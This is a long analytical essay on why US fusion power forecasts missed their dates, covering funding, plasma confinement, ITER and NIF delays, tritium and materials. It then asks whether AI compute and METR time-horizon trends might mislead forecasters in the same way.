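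*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the Act as calling for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. But Congress decides spending separately each year, and it did not provide that much. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, believed that private companies should pay for demonstration projects. Oil prices had collapsed by 1983, and most energy demonstration projects ended or shrank. Fusion survived because the administration regarded it as long-term research. The fusion budget peaked at about $450 million around 1984 and fell to about $360 million by the end of the decade, while inflation reduced what the money could buy.

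The worst loss was MFTF-B, a machine at Livermore that trapped plasma in a tube with strong magnetic fields at each end. The government spent close to $400 million building it but cancelled the programme as soon as it was finished, so it never ran an experiment. The budget could not cover the running costs of both MFTF-B and TFTR.

In 1990 an advisory committee under Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, recommended 2025 as the target date for a demonstration plant. It assumed the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. In 1995 a presidential panel under John Holdren, now a prominent sceptic of early dates, found 2025 reasonable if the money was available. The Department of Energy's plan needed $366 million for 1996 and as much as $860 million annually in later years, according to the American Institute of Physics.

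Congress instead cut magnetic fusion from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. Republicans had won both houses in the 1994 elections and wanted a balanced budget, and cheap oil made new energy sources seem less urgent. Congress also ordered the department to close TFTR, leave the ITER project and stop working to a schedule. In its guidance for the 1997 budget, Congress asked for "a constant level of effort" at $250 million (AIP, *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report*, 1996), and ERDA had used almost the same words to describe the path that might never produce a reactor.

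Conn's best evidence is that laser fusion fared differently. Throughout the late 1980s laser scientists asked for a machine big enough to reach ignition, and defence officials kept refusing. In 1992 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground, and weapons designers who had opposed the laser as a rival for money now needed it. The government approved NIF, and by 1999 the yearly budget for laser and related fusion work had passed $500 million, more than two and a half times its level in the 1980s. Conn writes that laser scientists had reported good results, but nothing spectacular enough to explain the change.

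Funding for magnetic fusion fell along with funding for other energy technology. Total federal spending on energy technology dropped from about $9.9 billion in 1978 to $1.9 billion in 1998, in 2020 dollars, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?*. Since the cuts hit every energy source, it is hard to blame them on problems in plasma physics.

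Even so, results mattered more than Conn's summary suggests. His own history describes officials refusing to build one large machine after discouraging experiments, and machines of MFTF-B's type had been performing below expectations when officials cancelled it. The website Fusion Energy Base attributes the 1996 cut partly to a judgement that the tokamak route would be too expensive with the technology of the time. Outside events seem to have set the total budget, and results influenced which machines got funded. Conn was also close to these decisions, since he chaired the committee that redesigned the programme after the 1996 cut.

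### Wrong about the money or wrong about the difficulty

A forecaster can miss a date by underestimating the work or by overestimating the budget. Let W be the cost of the remaining work and B the yearly budget. If the budget is steady, the work takes

years = W / B

Baldwin and colleagues estimated W at $18 billion and asked for about $600 million a year. At that rate the work would take 30 years and finish in 2020, the date they proposed. At the $318 million Congress was providing in 1990, it would take about 57 years and finish in 2047. The lower budget moves the date by 27 years even if the scientists were right about everything else.

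The strongest case for blaming the money is that ERDA's dates were conditional on funding that never came, so the absence of a reactor in 1998 is little evidence that the planners misjudged the difficulty. Dean went further in his 2002 article *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, writing that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years but that "a weak-willed government" would not manage and fund it properly. He was defending a plan he had helped write, and he ran a foundation that promotes fusion.

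But nobody has tested the estimate of W, because no government has paid for the whole plan. The best available evidence is that the dates of earlier milestones slipped even while money was plentiful. Between 1974 and 1979, the government spent nearly one and a half times as much on fusion as it had in the previous 23 years.

In 1973 officials said magnetic fusion was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach scientific breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 scientists expected it in the mid-1980s, about seven years later than forecast six years earlier. The date for laser fusion slipped faster. In 1975 officials told Congress to expect breakeven in 1978, but four years later they expected it between 1984 and 1988. GAO called the earlier predictions "overly optimistic" and blamed problems with some designs, which had forced researchers to turn to others.

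TFTR is a more direct test, because Congress paid for it. In late 1974 officials told fusion leaders to propose a machine that cost no more than $100 million. TFTR eventually cost more than $300 million, although Conn notes that inflation was very high at the time. It started in late 1982, more than a year after the date in ERDA's plan. It was meant to reach breakeven, a gain of 1, but by 1988 its best plasma would have had a gain of about 0.5 with the right fuel. No magnetic machine has reached breakeven yet. Generous funding did not keep NIF or ITER on schedule either.

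These failures show that scientists underestimated the difficulty, but they don't show by how much. Gain in magnetic machines rose more than ten-thousandfold in the 15 years before 1990, so a machine that came within a factor of two of its target was not a hopeless failure. Further progress required larger machines, which Congress did not fund.

Even people who wanted a faster programme expected some delay. Joe Gavin, a former president of the aerospace company Grumman, told Dean that trying to develop fusion in 20 years might take 25 or 30, while trying to do it in 50 would take at least 50. The same 25 to 50 percent overrun on ERDA's 22-year aggressive path would move the reactor from 1998 to between 2003 and 2009. By this rule of thumb, full funding would probably have produced a reactor later than planned, but much sooner than the actual budgets could.

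The budget was also part of what forecasters needed to predict. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in 1976 there was a one-in-five chance that Congress would fund the aggressive path for 22 years, and an even chance that the research would then keep to schedule. The chance of a reactor by 1998 would have been

1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10

ERDA's planners did not estimate how likely their programme was to be funded. That was reasonable in a planning document, but anyone who used their date as a forecast had to make that estimate. Conn's history suggests that the chance was low. The one long rise in magnetic fusion budgets lasted about ten years and began with an oil crisis that nobody in the programme had foreseen. Any forecast that assumes continued spending, as many AI forecasts do, needs its probability multiplied by the chance that the spending continues.

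### How a plan became a promise

In 1979 GAO found that the Department of Energy's budget requests had mentioned reactors that "might be operational in the first decade of the next century" without properly explaining how much research remained. Officials expected significant amounts of commercial fusion energy only between 2025 and 2050. The auditors recommended that the department clearly describe fusion as a long-term option with unknown potential. Officials agreed that it was long-term but wanted the description to also mention the high potential payoff.

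The 1980 Act made the problem worse. ERDA had offered dates from about 1990 to perhaps never, depending on money and results, and Congress chose one near the middle. The Act's opening lines call for a demonstration plant "before the end of the twentieth century". Carter opened his *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980) by giving the goal as a working plant by 2000 and expressing "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve a controlled fusion reaction. He did not mention in that opening how much money the date required.

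The Act set a national goal, but a goal with a date is easy to remember as a prediction. In 2000, a reader who knew only the Act could fairly conclude that the experts had been wrong about fusion. The 1976 plan had made its dates depend on funding, so its readers would first have asked how much Congress had spent. The "fusion never" chart includes that condition but omits the planners' warning that disappointing results could also delay the reactor.

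The U.S. Code (2024) still lists a working fusion demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century" among the aims of national policy.

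## Which technical obstacles did the fusion forecasts leave out?

More money would have brought fusion closer, but as ERDA's planners warned, disappointing results could also delay a reactor. Physicists could not reliably calculate how well a plasma would hold its heat until they had built the machine. Other obstacles were known early. Teller pointed out in 1958 that neutrons would damage a reactor's materials, but forecasters talked most about breakeven, a milestone that can be reached without solving that problem.

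### Plasma that would not stay in place

The earliest estimates greatly overstated how long a plasma would hold its energy. In 1946 the British physicists George Thomson and Moses Blackman applied for a patent on a ring-shaped fusion reactor with a radius of 1.3 metres, and expected its plasma to hold its energy for 65 seconds. Shubov (2021), in *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors*, calculates that they were wrong by a factor of at least 100,000, and finds the error understandable because they had no experimental data. ZETA, a fusion device that British scientists ran a decade later, held its energy for about a ten-thousandth of a second, according to Wurzel and Hsu.

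Dean explains that two nuclei approaching each other are about a thousand times more likely to bounce apart than to fuse, so the fuel has to stay confined long enough for many collisions. Magnetic fields steer charged particles, and physicists in the 1950s hoped that a field of the right shape would hold the fuel in. But in a simple ring, the field is stronger along the inner edge than the outer edge, so the particles drift out.

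A tokamak prevents this drift by driving an electric current through the plasma, which twists the magnetic field around the ring. But the current can make the plasma unstable. If the column of plasma bends slightly, the current's magnetic field gets stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out, until the plasma hits the wall. Experimenters found many instabilities like this, in which a small disturbance reinforces itself.

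Physicists never eliminated plasma instabilities, but they learned roughly where they begin and now try to keep their machines on the safe side. A density limit, found through decades of observation, caps how much plasma a tokamak of a given size and current can hold. A pressure limit caps how hard the plasma can push against a given magnetic field. Shubov writes that a working reactor must stay below 80 percent of the density limit, and by his figures ITER's design is at 84 percent. Running nearer the limits would improve performance but risk an accident that could wreck a machine worth billions. Designers therefore mostly can't use the cheapest ways to get more fusion out of a tokamak and need stronger magnets or a bigger ring instead.

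### Heating that made the plasma leak

Early tokamaks heated their plasma by running a current through it, as an electric heater warms its wire. This works badly at fusion temperatures. By Shubov's figures, plasma at about 116 million degrees conducts electricity 18 times better than copper, so the current hardly warms it. Experimenters therefore added beams of fast atoms and radio waves, and around 1980 they found that the more they heated the plasma, the faster it lost heat.

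A little algebra shows how bad this news was. Let P be the heating power and τ the energy confinement time. In a steady plasma the stored energy is P × τ, and the pressure rises in proportion to it. The triple product is proportional to pressure times confinement time, so

triple product ∝ P × τ²

If the confinement time τ stays the same, four times the heating power P gives four times the triple product. But in rules fitted to the experiments of the early 1980s, τ was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of P. Under those rules, four times the heating doubles the pressure and halves the confinement time, so the triple product does not change.

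Princeton's TFTR suffered from this because its designers had chosen breakeven as the target before anyone had seen the effect clearly. Even the 1988 estimate, a gain of about 0.5 with deuterium-tritium fuel, was too high. The best gain with that fuel was 0.28, in 1994, according to Wurzel and Hsu. The two figures may not count the heating the same way, but the forecast seems to have been nearly 80 percent too high, even though it was for an existing machine and only a few years ahead.

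In 1982 a German team found that above a certain heating power, the plasma suddenly calmed down and held its heat about twice as well. Physicists call this the high-confinement mode, and they designed ITER to run in it. Confinement still worsens in this mode as heating increases, but from a better starting point.

For more than 40 years, nobody could reliably calculate how much heating power a tokamak needs to switch into high-confinement mode. In 2026, physicists at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne published a model that can. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, reports that they simulated a tokamak under rising heating power, condensed the results into equations and checked the equations against real machines. In the model, turbulence near the plasma's edge generates flows that then suppress the turbulence. The power needed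 first falls and then rises with plasma density, so each machine has a density at which the switch takes the least power.

By the model's estimate, ITER needs at least 43 megawatts of heating power, and engineers plan to give it 73. SPARC, a tokamak that an American company is building, would need 26 megawatts and is expected to have 25. Engineers chose the sizes of both machines before this theory existed, using rules fitted to older, smaller machines.

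Shubov still counts heat loss among fusion's open problems. He puts the loss at 20 to 300 megawatts for a machine like the original, larger ITER design, and expects better figures only after someone has built tokamaks of that size. Physicists could not know whether the next machine would work well until they had built it. Some surprises were good, such as the Soviet T3 result of 1968 and the high-confinement mode. Still, a forecast that relies on good and bad surprises averaging out needs a very wide margin of error, and most fusion forecasts didn't include one.

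### Twenty doublings in 37 years

Despite these setbacks, fusion's progress was among the most impressive in technology. Shubov gives the best result of each period as plasma pressure multiplied by energy confinement time, in bar-seconds, which is the triple product in different units.

| Year | Best result (bar-seconds) | Years per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.000003 | |
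| 1970 | 0.0003 | 1.5 |
| 1980 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 4 | 2.2 |

From 1960 to 1997 the figure rose 1.3 million-fold. The number of doublings is

log₂(4 ÷ 0.000003) ≈ 20

in 37 years, or one every 1.8 years. Shubov puts the requirement for a deuterium-tritium reactor at 16 bar-seconds, four times the 1997 record and therefore only two doublings away. At 1.8 years each, the trend would have crossed the line around the end of 2000. Wurzel and Hsu calculate a lower threshold, 2.9 × 10²¹ in the usual triple-product units, for an ideal plasma with no impurities. That is about 9 bar-seconds, which the trend would have passed in 1999.

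The rise was already slowing, which is clearer in the records for individual machines than in Shubov's round numbers. In Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 compilation, the tokamak record rose 1,200-fold between the T3 in 1969 and Alcator A, a compact American machine, in 1978, doubling every 11 months. From then until TFTR set the present record in 1995, it rose only 33-fold, doubling every 3.4 years. Even at this slower pace, the record would have reached the ideal threshold in about 2001, so someone careful who noticed the slowdown would have got nearly the same date.

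In December 1988 *Physics World* quoted Paul Thomas of JET, the European tokamak in England, and Mike Key, a laser physicist at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, as saying that the next generation of experiments should be able to show ignition. Thirty years later, Thomas told Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, that the optimism had been "rather thoroughly dissipated" and that scientists had underestimated both the scale of the work and the difficulty of funding it. The National Ignition Facility eventually achieved ignition with lasers, but the forecast for tokamaks remains untested because none of the next generation has run.

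The tokamak record has stood since the 1990s. JET's best results from 2021 and 2023 are less than a third of TFTR's. The comparison is a little unfair, because JET's operators were running longer pulses to prepare for ITER, and they did set records for energy released in one shot, 59 and then 69 megajoules. But no tokamak since 1997 could have closed the remaining factor-of-four gap.

ITER should complete the last two doublings, and Wurzel and Hsu list its projected result under 2039. If the schedule holds and no smaller machine does so first, those two doublings will have taken 42 years, five years longer than the first twenty doublings took.

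TFTR's record also shows that the triple product tracks energy gain only loosely. When TFTR set the highest triple product of any tokamak, its gain was only 0.16, because much of that product came from a temperature far above the most useful one. JET's 1997 plasma reached the record gain of 0.64 without setting a triple-product record. In laser fusion, the triple product stops being a useful measure of progress once the fuel ignites. The best shots at the National Ignition Facility have lower triple products than some failed shots, because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner.

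### Why the curve stopped

Physicists made the early gains largely by running small machines better. Alcator A earned its record with an unusually strong magnetic field. Once they had used up most such improvements, the remaining route was size. Shubov's formulas for a tokamak of fixed shape reduce approximately to

pressure × confinement time ∝ B⁴ × R³

where B is the magnetic field and R the radius of the ring. With the same magnets, a fourfold improvement needs a radius about 1.6 times larger, and so a plasma with four times the volume. Doubling the field would do even better, but the superconducting magnets available when ITER was designed could not go much higher. The field at a tokamak's coils is two to three times the field in the plasma, and it destroys superconductivity if it gets too strong. Newer materials tolerate more, which is why some private companies now build smaller machines.

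The radius of tokamaks grew from 0.67 metres in the Soviet T1 of 1958 to 1 metre in T3, nearly 3 in JET and a planned 6.2 in ITER. TFTR cost a little over $300 million to build and ITER about $25 billion, roughly thirty times as much after inflation. One government could decide on TFTR within a few years, whereas several rival powers had to agree on ITER's design, its site and how to divide the bill.

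A graph of the triple product against time shows none of this. The gains came from money and machines, and the cost of each doubling was rising steeply. Plotting each record against the cost of the machine that set it would have given forecasters a much better chance of foreseeing the stall.

### ITER, always about fifteen years away

Work on the design that became ITER began in late 1985, after a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. By 1998 engineers had designed a machine with a radius of 8.14 metres and 1.5 gigawatts of fusion power. A 1997 presidential panel, quoted by Dean, put its cost at $11.4 billion. The partners could not find the money and settled on a smaller machine with a third of the power.

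Shrinking ITER also reduced its expected performance. Shubov rates tokamaks by a combination of magnetic field, radius and shape, and on his scale a machine like ITER needs a score of about 32 million to sustain its own burn. The old design scored 33 million, and the present one scores 14 million. ITER will therefore need outside heating throughout. Its goal is a gain of 10, half of what Wurzel and Hsu think a practical power plant requires, so at least one more machine would have to be built even if ITER fully succeeds.

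In *Fusion: It's time to color outside the lines*, Manheimer (2024), a retired US Naval Research Laboratory physicist who wants to move fusion money from magnets to lasers, writes that the smaller ITER's capital cost has grown from about $5 billion to about $25 billion. Shubov also gives the $25 billion figure. The larger design, which ITER's partners refused to pay for, was priced at $11.4 billion, or around $19 billion in 2021 money, so the smaller machine now costs more.

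ITER's dates have moved just as far. Shubov collected the first three in this table from sources published in the years shown, and the fourth comes from the schedule ITER's managers announced in 2024.

| Date given in | ITER to be running by | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2010 | 13 years |
| 2011 | 2026 | 15 years |
| 2018 | 2035 | 17 years |
| 2024 | 2039 | 15 years |

The 1997 date was for finishing the machine, and the later dates are for running it on deuterium and tritium, so the table exaggerates the first slip. The best comparison is between 2011 and 2024, when the partners had committed to the project and construction was under way. The date moved back 13 years in that time, a slippage rate of 1. Politics can explain much of the delay in the 1990s, but this later slip came after the decision to build.

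### The laser that should have worked in 2012

In the 1960s John Nuckolls of Livermore estimated that about 1,000 joules of laser light would create the conditions for fusion, but ignition eventually took two million. Kim Budil, the laboratory's present director, gave both figures at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) and explained that Nuckolls was working with a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation.

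A one-dimensional simulation treats the fuel capsule as a perfect sphere that shrinks evenly. When Dean described the method in 2002, he wrote that ignition would follow if the compression stayed symmetrical. By then Livermore's computer codes modelled many departures from the ideal, and they predicted that a laser of about 1.8 megajoules would be enough. The laboratory built one for $2.2 billion, started it in 2009 and aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012.

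The National Ignition Facility missed its ignition deadline by a wide margin. A year later, its best shot released 14 kilojoules, less than 1 percent of the laser energy. Simulations had predicted a rounder, cleaner implosion than the experiments produced. X-rays inside the gold can that holds the capsule pushed on it unevenly, and tiny flaws on the capsule's surface grew during the compression until capsule material mixed into the hot centre and cooled it. There was little room for such errors, because by Wurzel and Hsu's estimate only about 0.6 percent of the laser energy, or about 11 kilojoules out of 1.9 megajoules, ends up as heat in the centre.

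The experimenters then spent years improving the capsules, the symmetry and the shape of the laser pulse. Yields reached 53 kilojoules in 2017 and had barely changed by late 2019. When Windridge wrote in 2018, the latest yield was less than a thirtieth of what ignition required, and extrapolating from the results would have put success far in the future. But the yield jumped from 170 kilojoules in February 2021 to 1.3 megajoules that August, with the same laser energy, and passed breakeven in December 2022, four years after Windridge wrote.

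Fusion fuel near ignition heats itself, so a slightly better implosion can release many times more energy. This explains how good simulation codes could be so wrong about when ignition would happen. A modest error in the predicted pressure or purity of the fuel hardly matters far from the ignition threshold, but near it the same error determines whether the capsule ignites.

By April 2025 eight shots had passed breakeven. The seven after the first released between 2.4 and 8.6 megajoules, from nearly the same laser energy each time. The gains rose unevenly, from 1.5 to 1.9, back to 1.3, up to 2.4, back to 1.9, and finally to 4.1. Livermore's scientists have learned to ignite their fuel, but they cannot yet do it on demand, and a power plant would have to do it several times a second.

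### What breakeven does not touch

Wurzel and Hsu describe energy gain, economics and public acceptance as equally important requirements for commercial fusion. A record energy gain is no evidence about materials, fuel supply or reliability, which affect both economics and public acceptance.

The first difficulty is getting enough tritium, which decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. Experiments use small amounts from fission reactors. Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a fusion plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms a year, many times the world's annual supply. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron.

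Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which must breed a replacement from lithium, so there is almost no margin for loss. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a plant must breed at least 1.05 tritium nuclei for every one it burns, to cover decay and losses. Shubov cites an average of 1.2, which would be comfortable. But reaching that ratio requires lithium on nearly every side of the plasma, and the heating systems, pumps and instruments need openings there too. A plant that fell 5 percent short of replacing its tritium would need another 8 kilograms a year, with no obvious place to buy it.

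Those same neutrons also quickly weaken most structural materials and make steel and other metals intensely radioactive, as Holdren writes in his Belfer Center notes. Operators would have to replace inner parts often, perhaps too often to make money, while working on radioactive machinery. Rafelski and Steinmetz say that handling the neutrons while breeding tritium is the central unsolved challenge, and arguably harder than scaling up today's machines. They favour other kinds of fusion, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but Holdren has no such stake and reaches a similar judgement.

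Power plants also have to run nearly all the time. JET's record shot produced 69 megajoules of heat, or 19 kilowatt-hours, in six seconds. It needed about 500 megawatts of electricity, and Holdren estimates that the fusion power would have generated about 7 megawatts, roughly one-seventieth as much. Much of the electricity went into copper magnets. A power plant would use superconducting ones, so this ratio overstates the problem for a tokamak power plant. But JET's results don't show that such a machine could run for months.

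The gap is far wider for laser fusion. Holdren notes that the National Ignition Facility is lucky to manage two shots a day, while a plant would need about ten a second, over 400,000 times as many. Each target cost around $10,000 when he last checked, and the best shot so far would have produced at most about 1.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth perhaps 15 cents.

A forecast based on gain alone assumes that everything else will be ready at the same time. Suppose a plant needs enough gain, a tritium supply, durable materials and reliable operation, and each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by a given year. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is

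0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A forecaster could be right to feel confident about each part and still be more likely than not to miss the date.

### One step at a time, decades apart

The outlook is worse than that sum, because the four problems depend on one another and engineers cannot work on them all at once. To find out how a reactor wall ages, they need an intense stream of fusion neutrons lasting months or years. Particle accelerators can imitate part of this, but a complete test needs a machine that already sustains a strong fusion reaction. Nobody can learn how reliable a whole plant is until the plasma, the lithium blanket and the walls all work together. A delay in the first step therefore delays the last, and extra money for the last step does little to shorten the wait.

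In seventy years, only two tokamaks, TFTR and JET, have run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power plant would use. Physicists have therefore had few chances to see how a large magnetic machine behaves with that fuel.

Livermore's laser shows how much difference frequent attempts make. Its operators could change a capsule or a pulse and try again within weeks or months on a machine they already had. They passed breakeven a decade later than promised, then nearly tripled the gain in 28 months.

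ITER's partners agreed in 2006 to build it and expect its first full results in 2039. If those results disappoint and the next machine takes equally long, its results will come in 2072.

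## Do AI compute trends mislead as fusion's progress curve did?

Many forecasts of transformative AI extend a rising curve. Fusion forecasters could once do the same with the triple product, which doubled every 1.8 years until the 1990s and then stalled. The usual curve for AI is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The dashboard *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

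A long run of doublings does not rule out a stall, since fusion's progress stalled after twenty. Epoch AI finds that AI training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which comes to more than thirty doublings.

### How forecasters get from compute to a date

The link between compute and ability comes from scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. The loss fell smoothly as the compute C rose, roughly as

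loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts a model's loss by about 11 percent. This rule held over many powers of ten, which made spending on the next model look like a safe investment. But nobody has a formula for predicting from a model's loss which jobs it can do.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to bridge that gap in 2020 with a draft report on "biological anchors". She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the day, using biology as a guide. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to grow up. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution did about 10⁴¹. Her other estimates, based on how brain-sized neural networks might learn, fell between these two. She then assumed that better algorithms would shrink the requirement,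 that chips would get cheaper, and that companies would spend more on a single training run, up to about 1 percent of a large country's economy. The forecast date is the year in which someone can first afford the required compute.

Cotra's median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040, a slippage rate of −5. Her anchors constrain the date only weakly. They range from 10²⁴ calculations for one human childhood to 10⁴¹ for evolution, a gap that would take 24 years to cross even at today's pace of growth. The largest known training run, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times the childhood figure, to which Cotra gave little weight, and the economy has not been transformed. At the present pace, a run would reach the evolution figure around 2046, if anyone could pay for it.

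### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do rather than compute. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human completion time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent success rate.

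Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and is not even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

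The horizon's doubling time has shortened. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January, METR (2026) calculated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was around 3.6 months.

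A forecast that extrapolated the older pace would have been too cautious. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of about 4.9 hours. The table projects that figure one year ahead at each doubling time.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run pace, as of 2025) | 16 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 34 hours |
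| 89 days (models since 2024) | 84 hours |
| Reported | about 40 hours |

The comparison is rough, because the starting figure could be anywhere from 2.7 to 10.4 hours and METR added much longer tasks in between. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but it took about half a year longer.

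The doubling time of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Some of the early doublings were therefore easy, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

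The horizon must double 5.6 times to grow from one week to one working year, about 2,000 hours. It would get there in mid-2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every 210 days, the old rate. If the starting level is off by a factor of 2.3, the mid-2028 date moves by only about four months.

| Trend | Latest pace | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per leading training run | 5× a year | 4.4× a year since 2010, all AI models |
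| Cost of a training run | 3.5× a year | |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× a year | about 6× in 2023 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 14 points a year | 6 points a year for earlier types of model |
| 50 percent time horizon | doubles in about 3.6 months | about 7 months in the long run |

### Do the curves measure the goal?

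Fusion's curve tracked how well a plasma held its energy, but a power station also needs tritium, durable walls and reliability. AI's curves also measure only part of what is needed. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR warns that most jobs are messier. Its time horizons describe what a new hire or freelancer could do, who lacks an experienced employee's background knowledge. Agents performed substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

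*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tasks calling for judgement that METR added in November 2026. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a likely reason for these results. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and this is hard to do when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

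Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics, one of the fields where a computer can check the answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal, machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. Even so, the company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and revised fourteen others.

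The best evidence on ordinary work comes from inside the companies. OpenAI reported that in October its agents finished 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the gain. If METR's kind of curve is drawn through each month's two figures, it gives approximately these horizons for OpenAI's own work:

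| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80 percent figures are well outside the range OpenAI reported, but a separate estimate is close to them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) gives figures that work out to 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's model and 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, for the same models.

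Naam's critics reply that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would hold down the success rate however good the model was. They also suggest that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Both objections are reasonable. Still, if the 80 percent horizon kept growing as slowly as in the table, it would reach a working year in the mid-2040s, while METR's 50 percent horizon would reach one in 2028. Two data points are too few for a forecast, but the 18-year difference comes almost entirely from the choice of measure.

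Reliability is a problem in METR's own tests too. Metavert reports a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours at 50 percent success but only about 70 minutes at 80 percent. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, which matters most to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace because its 50 and 80 percent trends are so alike, but the OpenAI figures above give some reason to doubt that.

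Treating a time horizon as a countdown to transformative AI is almost the same mistake as treating breakeven as a countdown to a fusion power station.

### What each step costs

Tokamak progress stalled when the next step required a machine thirty times as expensive as the last. AI's steps are also getting more expensive. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, and

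3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which accounts for the whole fivefold growth in compute. Most of the curve is therefore a curve of spending. Each doubling of compute raises the bill by about 70 percent.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. After five and a half years of growth at that rate, it would cost $1 trillion, the price of about forty ITERs. Epoch AI describes capital spending across the whole AI industry as approaching that much a year. The present trend in spending can't last far into the 2030s, however much progress researchers make.

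AI differs greatly from fusion in that it has customers. According to Epoch AI, revenue and funding at Anthropic and OpenAI have grown fast enough for both companies to add compute faster than the world as a whole. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster offering. Fusion programmes had nothing to sell and depended for money on legislators whose interest rose and fell with the price of oil.

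Customers can leave too, and they have limited money. For the leading companies to keep adding compute at this pace, the whole industry would eventually have to build faster. Epoch AI writes that this would require dramatic economic changes because spending is already so high.

As with fusion, each step in AI costs more than the last, but AI already has paying customers. A date for transformative AI based on compute trends is still a conditional forecast, like ERDA's in 1976. It holds only if sales and investment keep growing fast enough to pay for the next training run, and forecasters rarely say how likely they think that is.

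### How long between attempts?

An AI company learns within months whether a training run worked, while ITER's partners expect to wait 33 years for its main results. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic. Leading models should reach that limit around 2027. Several companies train large models at the same time, and their researchers run many small experiments in between. A gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

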